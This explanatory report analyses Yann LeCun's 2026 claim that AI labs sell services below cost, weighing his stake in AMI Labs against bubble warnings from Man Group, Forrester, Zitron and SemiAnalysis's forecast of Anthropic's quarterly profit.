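AMI Labs raised its $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. That made the company worth about $4.5 billion on paper and gave the new investors about 23% of it. IBM lists Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia, Toyota Ventures and Samsung among the backers. Nvidia was also one of the main investors in OpenAI's March round, so at least one of AMI's backers has invested in both approaches.

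LeCun benefits if investors and researchers lose faith in LLMs. In his April slides, he tells scientists interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs, and says that in the long run AMI aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". In the near term, AMI competes with the LLM labs more for money and staff than for customers. AMI lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among its intended uses, while the LLM labs earn much of their revenue from coding and office work.

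A burst bubble could also harm him. AMI has no product and will probably need more money before it has one, and frightened investors might stop funding any AI company. A crash would also make chips cheaper and researchers easier to hire, which would partly offset the harm. His financial interest gives him a clearer reason to criticize LLMs than to want a crash.

His technical views also predate his company. He proposed JEPA in 2022 and called LLMs "doomed" in 2024, while he worked for Meta, which was developing its own LLMs. But JEPA was his idea, so he had a scientific reputation to defend, and that can bias a researcher as much as money can.

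LeCun's stake is a good reason to check his claims, but it does not make any of them false. Whether prices rose, how fast costs fell and which labs lost money are matters of record. His stake matters more for claims that nobody can check yet, such as how long investors will wait or whether reliable agents need world models, because the evidence he offers for them is mostly his own judgment. The labs' executives are no more neutral on these questions, since their companies depend on the opposite answer.

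## How analysts and industry figures responded

None of the companies LeCun criticized appears to have answered him in June or July 2026, and few other people did, but many discussed the same question without mentioning him. Investors and critics warned that the AI boom depended on borrowed money and on prices that were too low. The research firm SemiAnalysis, however, forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter, although LeCun had said that all the companies were losing money. Anthropic's adjusted profit later passed that figure, but its standard operating profit did not.

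### Replies to LeCun

xAI and SpaceX did not comment, according to The Next Web. Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have replied in public, and neither does any prominent economist or investor. The companies' silence is not an admission. SpaceX sold shares to the public that month, Anthropic had filed to do so on 1 June, and OpenAI filed a week later, according to PitchBook. US securities rules limit what a company may say about its prospects around a share sale, so all three had a reason to keep quiet whether or not LeCun was right.

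Journalists mostly accepted LeCun's argument about costs. The Next Web pointed out his stake in a rival approach, but added that this did not make him wrong and that the problem was "widely acknowledged". TechSpot took the operating loss of SpaceX's AI division as a sign that advanced AI was still extremely expensive to build and run.

The Next Web and The Decoder also mentioned Altman's remark that AI costs had become a "huge issue". Altman was talking about his customers' bills, which can be high even when the lab makes a good profit on them, so his remark does not show that labs sell at a loss. It is more relevant to LeCun's suggestion that labs raise prices, because customers who already complain about their bills may not accept higher ones.

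Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized LLMs for years, shared the story on X, where many users dismissed it. The reactions were divided and added no evidence about the labs' finances.

### Earlier warnings about a bubble

Industry leaders had been talking about a possible AI bubble for almost a year. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that some would lose a lot of money. A month later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, where LeCun then worked, said on the Access podcast that a collapse like those in railways and optical fiber was possible. But he thought building too slowly was a bigger risk for Meta than wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars.

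Altman and Zuckerberg were describing too much investment. LeCun also claimed that labs charge less than their services cost to run. The two problems can occur separately, since investors can pay far too much for a company that makes money on every sale.

The pricing argument also predates LeCun's interview. *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a blog post published five days after the interview, repeats a comparison its author had made a year earlier between AI companies and a drug dealer who gives away the first dose. According to the post, the companies subsidize their products to create demand, use that demand to justify huge investments, and hope users will be dependent enough to pay much higher prices by the time investors want a return. The post traces doubts about AI revenue back to September 2023, when David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital published *AI's $200B Question*.

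If the blog is right, the companies planned from the start to raise prices, one of LeCun's remedies. Whether the plan works depends on how many customers stay. Suppose a lab loses $10 a month on each user for two years, then raises its price enough to earn $10 a month from each. It recovers its losses in another two years if every user stays, but needs four years if half of them leave. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that neither could count on customers staying.

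### Man Group and the lenders

Man Group, one of the world's largest hedge fund companies, warned of an AI credit bubble about two days before CNBC published LeCun's interview. Hedgeweek's *Man Group warns of AI credit bubble as debt financing surges* reports that Sriram Reddy, the firm's head of client portfolio management, and other executives wrote that enthusiasm for AI had "encouraged significant overreach" in borrowing. Constantin counted the warning among the signs that the industry's bills were coming due that week.

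The executives relied on estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley, which put AI-related borrowing at about $400 billion in investment-grade bonds and $65 billion in high-yield bonds. Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds fairly safe, while high-yield bonds pay more interest because the borrowers are more likely to default.

| | Internet and technology companies, 2000–2001 | AI and data centers, estimate |
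|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | about $85 billion at the 2001 peak | about $465 billion |
| Share of all bonds issued | 14.5% on average | nearly 20% |

AI borrowing would be more than five times the dot-com peak in dollars, but about 1.4 times the peak as a share of the bond market. The share is a fairer comparison because the bond market has grown a great deal since 2001.

Man Group worried most about high-yield bonds and similar loans, because many of the borrowers spend more cash than they bring in. It also questioned whether newer cloud providers and data center operators would be profitable in the long run. But high-yield bonds make up only 14% of the estimated total, and most of the borrowing is by companies that rating agencies expect to repay it.

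Man Group's strategists also pointed out, in an outlook for the second half of 2026, that lenders carry the risk of delays and failures but do not share the gains if the boom succeeds. In an invented example, a data center company borrows for a year at 8% interest, and its lenders would recover half their money if it failed. For every $100 they lend, they gain $8 if the company survives and lose $50 if it fails, so the loan is worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 14%. A shareholder who would triple their money if the company succeeded and lose everything if it failed can accept up to about a 67% chance of failure.

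Lenders may stop funding AI, or demand much higher interest, while shareholders are still enthusiastic. LeCun said investors could not cover losses for very long. If Man Group is right, the money could run out first for companies that borrow to build data centers. Man Group's argument does not cover whether the labs charge too little.

Later that summer, some economists and officials discussed what AI might do to the wider economy. *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Reuters report that AI came up in nearly every conversation at the European Central Bank's annual meeting in Portugal. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, was among the optimists there, and Pearl called him a "cheerleader". On 31 July, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told the Washington Post that "this AI thing better work out", because there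 would be a problem if it did not.

Slok was concerned with how much damage a failure would do, not how likely it was. In October, Zitron (2026) quoted him in *AI Had Better Work Out* and added Federal Reserve figures showing that shares made up 37.9% of American households' wealth in the second quarter of 2026, up from 25.9% at the end of 2000. At that level, a 20% fall in share prices would reduce household wealth by about 7.6%.

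### Forrester on customers' costs

Like LeCun, Forrester thought labs were subsidizing use, and it expected Anthropic to charge businesses more once it sold shares. It cited the tighter usage limits and the fact that some organizations had cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of the expense. Forrester gave no figures for what the service cost to run, but expected to find them in Anthropic's prospectus.

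Forrester also expected Anthropic to focus on making Claude Code cheaper to run, in line with LeCun's second remedy, even if its abilities improved more slowly for a while. Forrester advised customers to avoid long contracts, consider models from several companies and link their AI spending to measurable results. Customers who follow this advice can leave when a lab raises its prices, so wider adoption would make it harder for labs to raise prices as Forrester predicted.

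### Zitron's case against Anthropic's profit

Anthropic's forecast of a $559 million operating profit for the second quarter was the main evidence against LeCun's claim that every company was losing money. Four weeks before LeCun spoke, Zitron argued in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (May 2026) that the profit came from favorable accounting and a temporary discount, and that the underlying business had not improved.

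Zitron's main evidence was SpaceX's prospectus, which showed that Anthropic would pay less than the usual $1.25 billion a month in May and June, two of the three months in the profitable quarter. The prospectus did not give the size of the reduction. At the full rate, the two months would have cost $2.5 billion, so an average discount of about 22% would have equaled the quarter's entire $559 million profit. Zitron's suspicion was reasonable if Anthropic was already using the full capacity. If SpaceX handed over the capacity in stages, the lower fee may have been the normal price for less computing.

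Zitron also noted that the forecast did not follow standard accounting rules, and he guessed at other ways Anthropic might have improved it. The company may have counted prepayments at once. If a customer pays $50 million for a year's use and the lab records all of it in the first month, revenue rises immediately but most of the serving cost comes later. Standard rules would spread the revenue over the year as the customer uses the service, or about $4.2 million a month if use is even. Zitron also suggested that Anthropic may have temporarily reduced its training.

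Zitron also doubted Anthropic's revenue figures. In March, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had told a court that its revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Zitron thought this was far too low to fit reports of about $4.5 billion in 2025 and $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's accounts show revenue for both periods close to the figures he questioned. Rao's statement was still true, because "exceeding" sets only a minimum. Anthropic also made a second-quarter profit after deducting pay in shares, so the profit did not depend on excluding that pay.

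Zitron expected Anthropic to pay SpaceX's full rate from July, so the third quarter is a better test of the discount's effect. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but would have made a profit without the donation-matching charge. If Anthropic did pay the full rate, its ordinary business was profitable without the discount.

Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's compute costs, $11.25 billion a quarter, was fairly close to the actual third-quarter figure of $9.9 billion. He assumed that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google as much as it paid SpaceX. He was wrong that costs always rise in proportion to revenue, since Anthropic earned far more per dollar of compute in 2026 than in 2025.

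One detail in Zitron's article does support LeCun's view that costs were falling too slowly. Zitron cites a January 2026 report by The Information that Anthropic had missed its gross margin target because inference cost 23% more than expected. A company can miss such a target even as costs fall, if it set its prices and budget expecting them to fall faster.

Zitron asked why Anthropic did not go public if it was so profitable, and the company filed to do so eleven days later.

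### SemiAnalysis and the $1 billion forecast

*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis on 8 July, made the most confident case for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis sells investors a detailed model that estimates AI companies' revenue and costs by product and customer type. Brookhart and colleagues wrote that Anthropic led the business market and was making money there, while OpenAI was "unfocused and money-burning". They therefore agreed with LeCun about OpenAI but not about Anthropic.

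The economist Brad DeLong reposted the article's introduction with his own commentary, in which he tried to work out the reasoning behind the forecast from the firm's other publications. DeLong (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, identified three main assumptions:

1. **Revenue grows very fast.** Anthropic's run-rate had risen from about $9 billion to over $44 billion in roughly a year, mostly because of coding agents.
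2. **Serving customers becomes much cheaper.** SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% within a year.
3. **Other costs grow more slowly than revenue.** Cloud companies pay for many of the chips and buildings, while Anthropic records most of the sales.

A run-rate of $44 billion is $11 billion a quarter. DeLong calculated that a 10% operating margin on $11 billion to $12 billion would give a profit of $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion.

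The second assumption conflicts with LeCun's premise about running costs. DeLong reports the firm's estimate that newer chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as Nvidia's H100, while each costs about 70% more to own and run. On those figures, each token is 10 to 18 times cheaper. That is much more than the typical yearly saving estimated in studies of prices, but a lab gets it only once, when it replaces its old chips, and only if it can find enough new ones.

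DeLong called the possibility of such a profit "a real shock" and doubted it would last. He asked whether Anthropic could keep growing so fast, whether chip makers and cloud companies would raise their prices, and whether businesses would reduce their AI budgets once the novelty wore off. SemiAnalysis expected chips to stay scarce until at least 2027, which would help labs charge customers more. But scarcity also allows suppliers to charge the labs more, as Anthropic found in the third quarter when it bought compute at short notice.

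Judging the forecast requires knowing which measure of profit it used, but Brookhart and colleagues did not define the term in their title or introduction. Fireside Alpha (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics*, summarized a podcast on which the firm's analysts discussed the numbers. The summary describes Anthropic's second-quarter profit as an operating profit that excluded share-based pay, then says the third quarter "could clear $1 billion". The forecast most likely used the same measure, though the summary does not explicitly say so.

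| Measure of Anthropic's third-quarter result | Result | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit, without share-based pay or the donation charge | about $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Operating profit without share-based pay | about $0.5 billion | No |
| Operating result under standard rules | −$0.6 billion | No |
| Net result | −$23.3 billion | No |

The first row uses the 15% adjusted margin that Sacra reports, and the second also subtracts the donation charge, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether the charge is counted. SemiAnalysis could hardly have foreseen the charge in July, and it had nothing to do with the cost of AI, so the adjusted figure is the fairest test of the firm's reasoning about the business. The forecast was too cautious by that test, mainly because revenue reached $17.0 billion. But it would have misled an investor who took "profit" to mean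 profit under standard accounting rules.

SemiAnalysis also supported part of LeCun's argument about subsidized use. According to Fireside Alpha, SemiAnalysis calculated that a $200 monthly plan gave a subscriber up to $8,000 of use at Anthropic's metered prices, or about $12,000 with OpenAI's Codex. It put Anthropic's gross margin on metered use at 85% or more. At an 85% margin, a subscriber who used the full $8,000 would cost Anthropic about $1,200, six times the fee, and Anthropic would lose money on anyone who used more than 17% of the allowance. SemiAnalysis put the break-even point for the top plans lower, at 5.7% to 10%, so it must have assumed that subscribers' use costs more to serve than the 85% margin implies.

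The analysts also estimated that metered customers supplied over 80% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue. The prospectus later reported a 79% share for the first nine months of 2026, enough to cover the cost of heavy subscribers without investors' money. OpenAI had a much weaker business and, by the analysts' count, 900 million free users to support.

Brookhart and colleagues went further, calling it a "base-case possibility" that Anthropic would become the first company worth $6 trillion. Even at 30 times yearly profit, that valuation would require $200 billion in profit a year, about 20 times Anthropic's adjusted operating profit at the third-quarter pace. A correct forecast for one quarter does little to support a valuation that depends on many years of growth.

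PitchBook was also positive but more cautious. It scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for quality and OpenAI 4.8, but listed gross margin among five pieces of missing information that investors needed to justify Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. Without that figure, neither LeCun nor his critics could show in June whether Anthropic sold its services for more than they cost to provide.

### What LeCun said later

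LeCun does not appear to have repeated, changed or withdrawn the warning as of early December 2026. He continued to criticize the labs, but on other grounds. In a Fortune interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called Amodei "completely deluded" about the dangers of AI and blamed recent incidents with AI agents on badly designed safeguards.

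He also said that Amodei and Altman harmed their own industry by telling people that AI could kill everyone, and called this "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This is a commercial criticism, but it concerns public fear of AI rather than whether the labs charge enough. LeCun does not seem to have commented on Anthropic's accounts either.
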